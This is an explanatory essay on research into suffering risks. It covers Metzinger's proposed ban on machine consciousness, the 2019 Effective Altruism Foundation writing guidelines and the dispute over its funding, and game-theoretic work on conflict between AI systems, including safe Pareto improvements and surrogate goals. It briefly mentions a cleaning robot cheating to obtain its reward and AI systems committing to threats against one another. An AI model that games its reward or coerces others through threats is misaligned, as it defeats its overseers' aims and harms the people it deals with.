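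Metzinger bases his case for the ban on the principle that nobody should risk adding to the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines could lead to what he calls an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in experiences that their owners would avoid if they could. Such an explosion might be irreversible, and because science has no good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate how likely it is. Metzinger considers it unethical to take a risk this large when its probability is unknown. He would pair the ban with research to reduce this ignorance, and would lift it early or extend it depending on the results.

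The rest of the article sketches what that research might look for. Metzinger proposes that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a state as its own.
3. It can have states with negative value, such as frustrated preferences, and these become part of its self-model.
4. It experiences those states as simply real and cannot recognise them as representations. Metzinger calls this "transparency" and compares it to looking through a window without seeing the glass. A person in severe pain cannot step back and regard it as a signal in the brain.

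Each condition is necessary, so engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of them. Metzinger does not claim that the four together are sufficient, but he would give moral consideration to any system that met them all. He wants researchers to stop well before that point and not deliberately create even a rudimentary artificial self.

He also suggests a unit of measurement, the single moment in which a system experiences a negative state as its own. If a program had ten moments of experience a second and one in a hundred were of this kind, it would have 8,640 such moments a day, and a million copies would have 8.64 billion. Copying could therefore multiply suffering quickly, but a simple count ignores intensity, so a day of mild boredom and a day of torture could have the same total. Metzinger acknowledges that intensity matters and offers frequency only as a starting point.

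The fourth condition suggests a way to build conscious machines that do not suffer. A system might register damage and avoid it without identifying with the damaged part of itself. Metzinger discusses Agarwal and Edelman's proposal that a machine could identify with bare awareness while its pain-like processes ran in the background, much as breathing does. They concede that a related design, in which the system recognises its own states as representations, would need extra computing and might be less efficient. That is a serious drawback if companies are competing, and Metzinger expects artificial suffering to become commercially attractive if it helps machines learn faster. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), a book chapter that starts from his case, casts doubt on whether anything could serve the function of pain without causing suffering.

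The most direct attack on the moratorium is *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), a journal article that calls Metzinger's argument unsound because it rests on a category error. A category error treats something as belonging to a kind that it cannot belong to, as when somebody asks what a number weighs. If the alleged error is thinking that computers could have experiences, Metzinger can reply that his argument assumes only that nobody knows whether machines will ever be conscious. A critic would then have to show that machine consciousness is impossible, or so improbable that the risk does not justify a ban.

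A short comment from one of the paper's reviewers may be more damaging. In an open review of an earlier version (2024), the reviewer observed that Metzinger's reasoning would also require a massive decrease in the human population. Every new person adds some suffering to the universe, and nobody can calculate how much. Metzinger's first premise allows for "very good reasons", which may cover having children. But if a future child's happiness can count as a good reason, perhaps a future machine's happiness can too. Metzinger avoids this by assuming that reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness, and for that he refers readers to a book by Magnus Vinding, a leading writer on suffering-focused ethics. His argument for the moratorium therefore depends on a moral view very similar to the institute's.

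The ban would also be hard to enforce. A developer who believes that machines cannot be conscious does not "knowingly" risk making one that is, so the ban would bind mainly the researchers who take the danger seriously. The summary at the top of *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, a popular version of the argument, avoids this loophole by calling for a ban on all AI research until people can be sure that machines will not have hellish lives. Few readers are likely to accept a ban that broad.

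Two further papers in *Inquiry* looked for measures less strict than a ban. In *Digital suffering*, Saad and Bradley (2022) proposed that developers build only those advanced systems whose experiences they can infer, watch them for signs of suffering and keep them out of the states that produce it. The inference relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a switch swaps part of a person's brain for a chip that works in exactly the same way. If the chip changed the person's experience, flipping the switch back and forth would make the experience flicker, but the person would notice nothing, because everything that governs noticing would work as before. Chalmers found that implausible and concluded that systems that work in the same way have the same kind of experience. His argument helps little with systems built very differently from human brains and most with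 detailed copies of them, which is why Saad and Bradley preferred such copies to other kinds of digital mind.

Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, doubted that science would show in time whether AI systems can suffer. He called for an approach that does good, guides action, is feasible and reflects how little anyone knows. Waiting for a theory of consciousness tends to fail one of the last two requirements. Dung instead favoured combining expected-value calculations with public deliberation, which can guide decisions before the science is settled.

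### Who uses this work

A copy of the *Inquiry* article downloaded some time after publication listed 919 views, and the Future of Life Institute devoted a podcast episode to Sotala and Gloor's paper. This shows that some people noticed the papers, but later works that discuss them give a better idea of who found them useful.

| Later work | Field | Paper it takes up | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirkovic | Futures studies | Torres on space | Rejects the main argument |
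| *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* | Philosophy of mind | Metzinger | Starts from his case and doubts a way out |
| *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* | Philosophy | Metzinger | Rejects the argument |
| Knutsson | Ethics | Sotala and Gloor | Draws on their account of what makes s-risks more likely |

None of the four works is a machine learning paper, but four are far too few to estimate a proportion, and a list of works about suffering will naturally lean towards philosophy. Still, they show two kinds of uptake. Metzinger and Torres drew replies from people who disagreed with them, which is how a philosophical debate normally grows. Knutsson, a former researcher at Sotala and Gloor's institute, used their paper as background.

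*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a well-known safety paper from the same period, described five engineering problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from cheating to obtain its reward. It has thousands of citations, far more than any paper on s-risks. Much of that difference reflects the size of the audience, since machine learning researchers write many more papers than moral philosophers do, and a standard reference can collect hundreds of citations from introductions that barely discuss it. It would be fairer to compare papers on s-risks with other philosophy articles of the same age. *Concrete Problems* also differs in content. An engineer can test a fix for reward cheating and publish the result, but would find very little to test in Sotala and Gloor's paper.

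It did not draw much on machine learning either. Its 75 references include moral philosophy, psychology, forecasts about superintelligence and several works of fiction. The references closest to AI engineering are a few papers on how to specify human values, two of them from a workshop on AI and ethics.

General surveys of AI risk could introduce the subject to a wider audience. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by two researchers at the French Center for AI Safety, has separate sections on deception, biological weapons and mass unemployment. It discusses s-risks in an optional note, which follows another on the loss of purpose people might feel if machines did everything better. For s-risks, the chapter cites Althaus and Gloor, DiGiovanni and an essay by Tobias Baumann, all published by institutes or charities. It cites none of the journal papers, although Sotala and Gloor's had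 been available for eight years.

The chapter's general framework also leaves little room for the subject. It reproduces a version of Bostrom's chart of risks on which the worst level of severity is "crushing", a category that covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. Sotala and Gloor had argued for a further level, "hellish", because some lives are worse than death. Without that level, a painless extinction and a universe of torture fall in the same category. The textbook suggests that peer review had not changed which texts a sympathetic reader would cite, though one textbook cannot show how surveys in general treat s-risks.

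### The charge of selective citation

In an essay on his website, Knutsson (2019) offered an explanation for this kind of neglect. He accused people in effective altruism and existential risk research of citing their colleagues and leaving out rival views, to a degree he had not seen elsewhere. He had worked at the Foundational Research Institute and holds some of those views himself. The essay also describes pressure over his *Inquiry* article. His complaint about citations is easier to check than most of his others because he named his examples.

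One was a syllabus for university lecturers from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement. Its unit on the far future lists seven texts. Knutsson wrote that the charity's trustees had written half of them, but they wrote three. His wider point holds up better. Bostrom wrote two of the others and Jason Matheny, who had once been affiliated with Bostrom's institute, wrote another, so six of the seven came from a small circle. The unit omitted philosophers such as David Benatar and Christoph Fehige, who doubt that creating happy people is valuable.

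In a 2017 report on governing existential risks, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that people can reasonably reject the claim that preventing extinction has vast expected value. Their footnote to that sentence cited only a dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who defends the claim.

Knutsson also criticised two researchers at Bostrom's institute for a 2017 paper on biosecurity. They wrote that most in-depth philosophy gives future generations no less inherent value than the present one, and so they counted all the lives that extinction would prevent as part of its harm. This treats two separate questions as one. Many philosophers agree that a person's suffering matters just as much if it happens in 300 years. They disagree much more about whether it is a loss when a happy person never comes into existence, and the estimate of extinction's harm depends on the answer. A reader who saw only the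 works cited in the paper could easily miss this dispute.

These examples give the charge some support, but Knutsson chose them himself. Nobody has compared citation habits in existential risk research with those in other small fields, where colleagues also cite one another heavily. Independent critics have noticed something similar. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates existential risk studies, and that its utilitarian and longtermist assumptions do not represent the values of most people. They criticise the field's ideas more than its citations, but a field with one dominant outlook is likely to produce one-sided reading lists even if nobody intends it.

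The s-risk literature does somewhat better on the same test, but doesn't fully pass it. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote eight of the items in Sotala and Gloor's reference list, Yudkowsky five, and Sotala and Gloor themselves another five. Together these make up nearly a quarter of the list. Sotala and Gloor did cite opponents, including Shulman and West, and discussed their arguments fairly. Yet they cited Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism only as a source for one version of the theory, without mentioning that Ord rejects it. They also chose not to survey the intuitions that count against prioritising suffering, though they say so in a footnote. Knutsson's 2025 article similarly cites a paper by Knutsson and Vinding for the idea that positive wellbeing might not exist.

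Some people close to the existential risk field do discuss the alternatives. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, a survey from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, gives about six pages to total utilitarianism and the same to prioritarianism and egalitarianism, which give extra weight to the worst off or to equality. It also covers perfectionism, conservatism and several approaches to risk. A philosopher could learn from it that the value of humanity's survival is an open question. Knutsson's charge therefore fits material written to recruit or persuade better than specialist philosophy. The charge also cannot explain why machine learning researchers ignored the s-risk papers, since most of those researchers would never have read the syllabus.

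## 2019: a million-dollar grant, writing guidelines and unpublished research

The pressure Knutsson described over his *Inquiry* article grew out of writing guidelines from 2019. Managers at the Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran the institute where he had worked, wrote them for people who discuss the long-term future with the aim of reducing suffering. That July, Open Philanthropy awarded the Foundation $1 million over two years for research, general operations and grants to others. The award averaged $500,000 a year, about half the Foundation's planned spending for 2020.

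Nick Beckstead, the philosopher whose dissertation featured in Knutsson's complaints about citations, worked at Open Philanthropy and was one of two people who investigated the grant. He also wrote companion guidelines for authors concerned with existential risk.

| 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Foundation managers write the first version of their guidelines |
| 3 July | Beckstead makes the last dated update to his |
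| 18 July | Stefan Torges, a co-director of the Foundation, sends both documents to Knutsson |
| July | Open Philanthropy awards the grant |
| 10 September | The Foundation updates its guidelines |
| 16 October | Knutsson publicly criticises the guidelines and the grant |
| December | The Foundation announces that it is making the guidelines public |

### What the Foundation asked of authors

Vollmer and colleagues wrote for their wider community as well as for staff, and wanted their advice followed in everything made public, from social media posts to scholarly publications. They advised authors to avoid prompting anyone to consider causing human extinction, treat opposing views charitably, promote compromise between people with different values, and describe suffering vividly only when necessary for the argument.

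The advice about extinction mattered most for research. Vollmer and colleagues recommended discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They thought such texts would do about as much good with less danger, since plenty of theoretical articles already existed. They advised writers to reconsider publishing any text that centred on the option of destroying the world or praised efforts to bring extinction about. The warning links to Knutsson's article on the world-destroyer objection and to an essay by Metzinger in which a benevolent AI system concludes that humanity would be better off not existing. The Foundation appears to have considered both texts risky.

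Authors could also send such material to researchers as a PDF or shared document and keep it off the public internet. Vollmer and colleagues thought this preserved many of the benefits, and wrote that the Foundation had already raised awareness of s-risks this way.

Under the guidelines, anyone who still wanted to publish on the fundamental questions should go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the other side. They should include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. Vollmer and colleagues suggested references including Beckstead's dissertation and works by Bostrom, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, but left the choice to the author and warned that some might not suit academic writing.

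A checklist at the end advised authors to picture their "least sophisticated reader" and ask whether that person might come away in favour of extinction. Philosophers writing for a journal usually worry about the most sophisticated reader, who will find any gap in the argument. An author can try to satisfy both, but the strongest possible defence of a bleak conclusion, which a referee might like, will tend to fail the Foundation's test.

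### Three beliefs that could lead to violence

Vollmer and colleagues feared that a reader might do something terrible after combining three beliefs:

1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. People should always maximise expected value as they see it, even against common-sense morality and the views of most other people.
3. People should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

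Someone who holds all three beliefs might conclude that ending humanity is a duty and look for a way to do it, while someone who holds only the first may just be gloomy. Vollmer and colleagues thought the combination greatly increases the risk of harm, though it does not always lead to harm. They already argued against the second belief, but were unwilling to discourage the third because it is a core idea of effective altruism. They therefore proposed to promote the first less as well.

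Suppose a text reaches 10,000 people, and a tenth of them hold each belief, independently of the others. Ten readers will hold all three. Halving the share who hold the first belief would leave five, and so would halving the share who hold the second. Reducing the second would interfere much less with research, because almost everyone agrees that it is dangerous, while s-risk researchers need to be able to discuss the first. Nobody has measured how common the beliefs are or how often they occur together, and Vollmer and colleagues knew of no case of such violence.

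The first belief is also partly a moral judgement. The many suffering-focused researchers who expected a good future could easily have followed the advice to keep quiet about pessimism. But a philosopher who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture will judge almost any long future to be bad overall, however well it goes for most people. The advice was therefore most restrictive for people with the strongest suffering-focused views, which are the ones moral philosophers have debated most.

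### Beckstead's companion guidelines

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked authors on the other side to give suffering-focused concerns more room. He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a deeply flawed future, perhaps because of a war between AI systems or a single world power with bad principles. He also asked them not to leave readers thinking that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, is only about preventing extinction, and to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average.

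Beckstead put one request in bold because the Foundation particularly cared about it. He asked authors to mention, where appropriate, ways to reduce astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment that aim above all to limit the damage. The request applied only if the author was comfortable with it, the audience was open to unusual ideas, and the author followed the Foundation's guidelines.

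He also recommended four texts from the s-risk literature, including Sotala and Gloor's article, and suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask Vollmer or Gloor for comments. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and two other organisations endorsed his guidelines, as did Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman. The guidelines gave a small institute with few academic readers access to some of the movement's most widely read authors.

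The exchange may not have been fair. When the Effective Altruism Foundation described both documents in its review of 2019, a reader commented that they looked "a bit asymmetric as a trade". Anyone who values future happiness already has reason to worry about flawed futures, so mentioning them is a small concession, whereas suffering-focused authors had to present arguments against their own moral view. The Foundation replied that both documents encouraged authors to acknowledge moral uncertainty while representing their own views honestly, and that balanced writing would persuade more effective altruists. It added that the benefit outside the movement was less clear.

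The reader had a point, because Beckstead asked his side to disclose its moral assumptions but not to cite the best arguments against them.

### Knutsson's case

Knutsson considered the guidelines and the grant parts of a single deal. He thought Open Philanthropy had given a large sum to an organisation whose managers were urging researchers, including university employees, not to promote a view that Beckstead opposed. The managers were also encouraging those researchers to cite Beckstead and his colleagues, and readers of the resulting papers would not know about any of this. He believed the deal undermined the freedom to pursue ideas and test them against one another.

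Knutsson's most concrete example concerned his own article on the world-destruction argument. On 26 July, after *Inquiry* had accepted it, Torges wrote to ask whether he had considered changing its title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, replying that the article was already being copy-edited and that he reacted negatively to the question. Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson accepted that colleagues may suggest improvements at any stage, but he objected to this suggestion because, in his view, Torges had just made an agreement with a grant investigator who was likely to dislike the paper.

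Two other examples are less certain. Knutsson had told Torges about a seminar where a philosophy professor would argue that it is "not unreasonable" to think extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson did not know what Torges said, and thought it would have been fine to warn the professor about extremists. In September someone quoted Knutsson's article on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked how utilitarians feel about killing people and replacing them with happier beings. According to Knutsson, Vollmer wrote to him that he had spoken to this person beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

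Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Some of those who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines had spent years promoting forms of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, which critics have long said can justify killing. Knutsson argued that if they worried about readers acting on dangerous ideas, they should have worried about their own. This is a fair test of consistency, and the companion guidelines partly meet it. Beckstead warned that naive consequentialism could cause real harm, asked authors to discuss moral uncertainty and cooperation as safeguards, and repeated the stand against violence largely word for word. But he did not ask them to play down the vast value of the future, even though belief in that value is what could motivate a violent optimist.

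Readers on the forum were mostly unsympathetic. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one commenter called guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "very reasonable". The same commenter objected that Knutsson had published private messages and had not offered the people he accused a chance to reply. Another wanted the essay to be better researched and a third as long. Yet another commenter defended Knutsson's demand that academics represent opposing views fairly. Knutsson reported mixed reactions from philosophers, one of whom thought the arrangements sounded corrupt.

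He conceded that he did not have conclusive evidence for everything, attributed no malicious intentions to the Foundation's managers and called Torges a nice guy. He explained that he had not sought comments first because he lacked time, doubted he would get honest answers and feared for his safety.

### The Foundation's case

Concern about violence was the Foundation's most serious reason for the guidelines, but it had others. Vollmer and colleagues argued that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and so increase suffering. They also argued that even the suspicion that their community favoured such an attempt could shut it out of AI alignment research and put off recruits and large donors, echoing Tomasik's older warning about becoming a despised group. Finally, they thought that people owe some consideration to those with different values, and cited common sense,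 Kantian ethics and decision theory in support.

The guidelines directed authors to choose honesty over cooperation where the two conflicted, and Beckstead similarly told his authors to side with the truth. He specified that nobody should cite work that did not deserve it or treat an idea as more plausible than they believed it to be. These clauses rebut the charge that the guidelines required deception. They are a weaker defense against the charge of suppression, because an author can leave out a bleak conclusion without saying anything false.

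According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, researchers on s-risks and existential risks had hardly worked together until 2018, so s-risk work had received less attention. After asking for feedback, the Foundation decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would have done instead. People who accept such an invitation are likely to be sympathetic, but a small institute could reasonably count this as progress.

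When Torges sent Knutsson the documents, he acknowledged that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but he expected a net gain because authors with a wider readership would take the Foundation's concerns into account. The Foundation's staff had already commented on important texts by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

### How strong the evidence is

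Knutsson's claims rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Beckstead worked on guidelines with the Foundation and investigated its grant | Published documents |
| The Foundation expected its guidelines to interest large funders | A published document |
| The Foundation would promote pessimism less | A written message that Knutsson quotes |
| Torges suggested a new title or abstract | A written message that Knutsson describes, with part of his own reply |
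| The guidelines were binding on the Foundation's staff and grantees | His understanding of a conversation |
| Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them | His inference from a conversation |
| Knutsson could probably get funding if he followed them | His recollection |

The strongest evidence of a link between the guidelines and the money is the Effective Altruism Foundation's own review of 2019, in which it wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. Two years later, the Center on Long-Term Risk extended its "commitment" to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022 after talking to Open Philanthropy staff, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*.

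None of this proves that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines. A funder worried about violence might have felt safer supporting a group that had taken a clear stand against it. But even without a formal condition, researchers who believe a large donor prefers less pessimism have a financial reason to write less pessimistically.

In an exchange he published on 10 November, Knutsson (2019) asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, explicitly or implicitly, and whether anyone there had told the Foundation that guidelines would make a grant larger or more likely. He also asked whether Beckstead had worked on the guidelines as part of his job, and whether Open Philanthropy had tried to influence what other grantees wrote about ethics. According to Knutsson's summary, a communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing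 to add to its grant page.

In a second exchange, which he published two days later, Knutsson (2019) asked Torges who had chosen the suggested readings and requested the July version of the guidelines. Knutsson no longer had access to it and suspected that the September version was milder. Torges first replied that he could not share further information, and then that the Foundation did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue.

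The published documents partly answer one of these questions. A footnote in the Foundation's guidelines credits Beckstead with the examples of unacceptable violence, such as robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a good cause, so he contributed to at least that part of the text. Whether he also influenced the advice on pessimism or the reading list remains unknown. Refusing to answer a hostile critic left outsiders unable to rule out the worst interpretation, though it was not an admission. The Foundation later acknowledged that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

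Other academics may also have been uneasy. On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson if he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson did not feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his academic position, "similar to GPI's reservations". GPI, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is not among the organisations that endorsed Beckstead's document. Researchers employed by charities can adopt a common policy on what to emphasise more easily than university philosophers can, because a university expects its staff to follow arguments to whatever conclusions they support.

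### Research that stayed private

The guidelines allowed research to be circulated privately, which the institute was already doing. In 2019, for example, it shared nine internal papers at its workshops. The Effective Altruism Foundation was satisfied with its drafts that year but admitted that it had fallen short of its goals for written work to publish or share with peers. It also lacked a lead researcher with academic experience. Some papers probably went unpublished because they were unfinished.

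The pattern continued after the institute took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* described the year's successes as mostly internal progress and listed ten public items: seven forum posts or series of posts, a draft, a preprint and a workshop paper. None was a journal article, although a philosopher with a grant from the institute's fund published two articles in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal. In the institute's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the number of research reports rose to twelve.

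That year the Center on Long-Term Risk also gave a principled reason for leaving much of its research unpublished. It considered making s-risks more salient potentially harmful, but did not spell out the harm. It may have meant Yudkowsky's worry about helping extortionists choose their threats, or the Foundation's older fear about pessimistic readers. Secrecy makes more sense as a response to the first danger, because a paper on how to make AI systems bargain peacefully is unlikely to persuade anyone that humanity should end.

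In 2022 the institute's largest research group, which studied the causes of conflict between AI systems, did not share "a significant majority" of its work with its intended audiences, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Much of the work was unfinished, and the group planned to submit some of it to academic venues. Two other researchers had many ideas they had not written up. The trustees added in the Center's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) that staff had shown some internal documents to selected outside researchers.

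By 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk was more selective about what it left unpublished. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, staff wrote that much of their research on "strategic readiness" stays non-public. This research asks when an attempt to reduce s-risks would help and when it might backfire, and its main users are the center's own researchers. They publish much of their experimental work on language models.

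This secrecy is in tension with one of the purposes listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page, which is conducting research and "publishing the useful results thereof to the general public". The word "useful" leaves room for judgement, and a charity has good reason not to publish a result it believes is dangerous. But outsiders cannot tell whether a missing paper is dangerous, unfinished or weak.

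### What private circulation cost and gained

An academic who reads a private draft usually cannot cite it in a way that lets readers check the argument, so citation counts understate the institute's influence by an unknown amount.

Leaving research unpublished also limits its influence. Doctoral students looking for a topic cannot build on a paper they have never heard of, and critics cannot correct its mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged in its report on 2021 that it lacked systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers", and that unpublished work made it difficult to review its progress publicly. By the following year it was collecting feedback by submitting articles to journals and conferences and sending drafts to outside experts.

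Two examples from 2022 suggest that publishing more might have helped the institute reach outside researchers, but would not have guaranteed an audience. That year the researcher Tristan Cook published a model of how likely humanity's descendants are to meet alien civilisations. He had written it mainly to help the institute set its own priorities, but a specialist on extraterrestrial civilisations cited it, and the economist Robin Hanson encouraged him to publish it academically, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. A series of posts by his colleagues on conflict between AI systems, published the same year, drew little response.

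The other example supports the private approach. Adrian Hutter, a researcher at Google, wrote a paper on how AI systems might learn to cooperate when each can inspect the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported that conversations at one of its 2019 workshops had inspired the paper. The workshop thus led to public research by someone outside the institute, but readers who found the paper through its subject would have no reason to connect it with s-risks.

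The Effective Altruism Foundation was willing to accept fewer academic readers because it was mainly trying to reach longtermists. It explained that work on s-risks draws on computer science, economics, political science and philosophy, and that few researchers can combine these fields. It therefore focused on making s-risks an established priority among longtermists, who already had varied backgrounds and shared some of its assumptions. A workshop or a comment on somebody's book could achieve more with them than a journal article.

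In its plans for 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it was in contact with several universities about founding an academic institute, perhaps on decision theory and AI. Staff expected a university affiliation to bring prestige and attract different researchers, but also to limit what they could study, and they intended to keep part of their work outside the university.

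## 2019 to 2026: the same researchers in machine learning venues

The institute was writing for academics outside philosophy before it approached any university. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics at North Carolina State University, as a part-time researcher. That year the foundation worked mainly on conflict between AI systems. Game theorists, political scientists and machine learning researchers already studied conflict, and they could judge a paper on the subject by its proofs or experiments, whatever they thought about the moral importance of suffering.

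### Clifton's agenda

Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) listed research questions about how to prevent disastrous failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The Center on Long-Term Risk explained the choice of this subject in a preface posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. It ranked conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risk, and wrote that threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Althaus and Gloor had described this extortion problem in 2016.

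The agenda was a standalone document, and a reader could easily start it without reading the preface. In the introduction, Clifton wrote about destructive conflict, coercion and "potentially-catastrophic inefficiencies", but not about s-risks or suffering. He labelled each part with the academic fields it drew on, such as international relations, behavioural economics and formal epistemology.

Some of the most distinctive topics in s-risk research did not fit this format. The Effective Altruism Foundation listed several that it considered very important but had left out of the agenda, including sadism and hatred, rights for digital minds, near misses and the moral relevance of artificial consciousness. The agenda covered topics that established disciplines already had tools to study.

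One of those tools was the theory of why rational opponents go to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer. Clifton used the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for why they fight anyway. The two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, they may have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

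Clifton found the last explanation the least convincing because of an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them, the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each side. War is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker one. If both trusted the same war simulator, they could let one simulated war decide who gets the whole territory. That would be worth 60 to the stronger country and 40 to the weaker one, 20 more than war for each. But they would still have to agree on the odds, and the loser would have to honour the result, so Fearon's other two problems would remain.

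AI systems may be able to bind themselves to a course of action more firmly than people can, which could help with trust but also creates a new danger. Clifton illustrated the danger with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. In his version, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if neither swerves, each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both want to do it first, and they crash if they do it at the same time. AI systems might likewise rush to commit to carrying out threats. Letting them inspect each other could expose such commitments early, but it would also make the commitments more useful, since a threat works only on someone who knows about it.

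### Safe Pareto improvements

The best-known technical idea from this line of work is the safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer, both then at Duke University, presented it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) at AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting AI agents. They asked whether people who delegate a negotiation can make its possible failure less harmful without predicting how their delegates will negotiate.

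In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each can raise an army or not, and can either demand the desert or hold back. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff and the second is Bobbesia's.

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Army, demand | Army, hold back | No army, demand | No army, hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
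| Army, hold back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, hold back | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments leave the decision to two expert negotiators, Alice and Bob. The solution then works as follows:

1. Raising an army is always better for a country than not raising one, whatever its rival does. Alice and Bob will therefore consider only the four cells in the top left corner.
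2. If both demand the desert there, they go to war and each country gets −3. Nobody knows how likely this is, because the game has several reasonable solutions and even brilliant negotiators may not settle on the same one.
3. The parliaments instruct Alice and Bob to choose only between the two options without an army. They also tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1.
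4. To Alice and Bob, the new game looks exactly like the old one with different labels. They should therefore demand the desert in the same circumstances as before.
5. If they would have gone to war, their countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Every other result has the same payoffs as before.

Neither country can lose from the change, and both gain if the negotiators would otherwise have fought. In the paper's notation, Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the substitute, Π gives the outcome the negotiators reach, and u gives the real payoffs. The substitute is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain that u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every original player.

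The result holds only if each parliament can see the other's instructions and the negotiators are bound by them. The instructions must also take effect only if the other side gives matching ones, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assumed that removing options that are always worse does not change how the negotiators play, and that the negotiators play two games with the same structure in the same way. Human negotiators might well violate the last assumption, because people who would hesitate to risk a war may be bolder when they know there are no soldiers. The assumption is more plausible for software that responds only to the payoffs it receives.

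A serious objection is that making conflict less harmful encourages bigger demands. Suppose Alice and Bob each demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. Each country then averages 0.75 in the original game and 1 in the substitute. Now suppose Aliceland replaces Alice with a negotiator who always demands the desert. In the original game, Aliceland would gain nothing, because the losses from additional wars would cancel out the gains from additional victories. In the substitute, Aliceland's average rises to 1.75 and Bobbesia's falls to 0.25, less than the 0.75 it averaged when war was possible. If Bobbesia expects this, it should refuse the arrangement.

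The original guarantee still holds because it compares the two games with the same negotiators, but it does not show that countries would keep those negotiators. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One proposed remedy is for each side to prove that its demands do not depend on whether the other joins the arrangement. Even this may be too weak, because an AI system might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had been told from the start that the rival would refuse.

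In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) examined whether such arrangements are in each agent's own interest. According to DiGiovanni, the paper gives conditions under which they are. The agents must be able to check how their rivals would have behaved in other circumstances, and must not expect those who refuse an arrangement to punish those who accept it.

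Another example of a safe Pareto improvement, the surrogate goal, makes the connection to suffering clear. An agent that wants to prevent suffering could build a successor that also wants to prevent something harmless, such as the creation of a particular meaningless object, and cares about that very slightly more. An extortionist would then do better to threaten to create the object than to threaten to cause suffering. The successor would give in as often as the original agent would have, but if it refused and the extortionist carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld has also worked with Clifton and others on giving language models surrogate goals.

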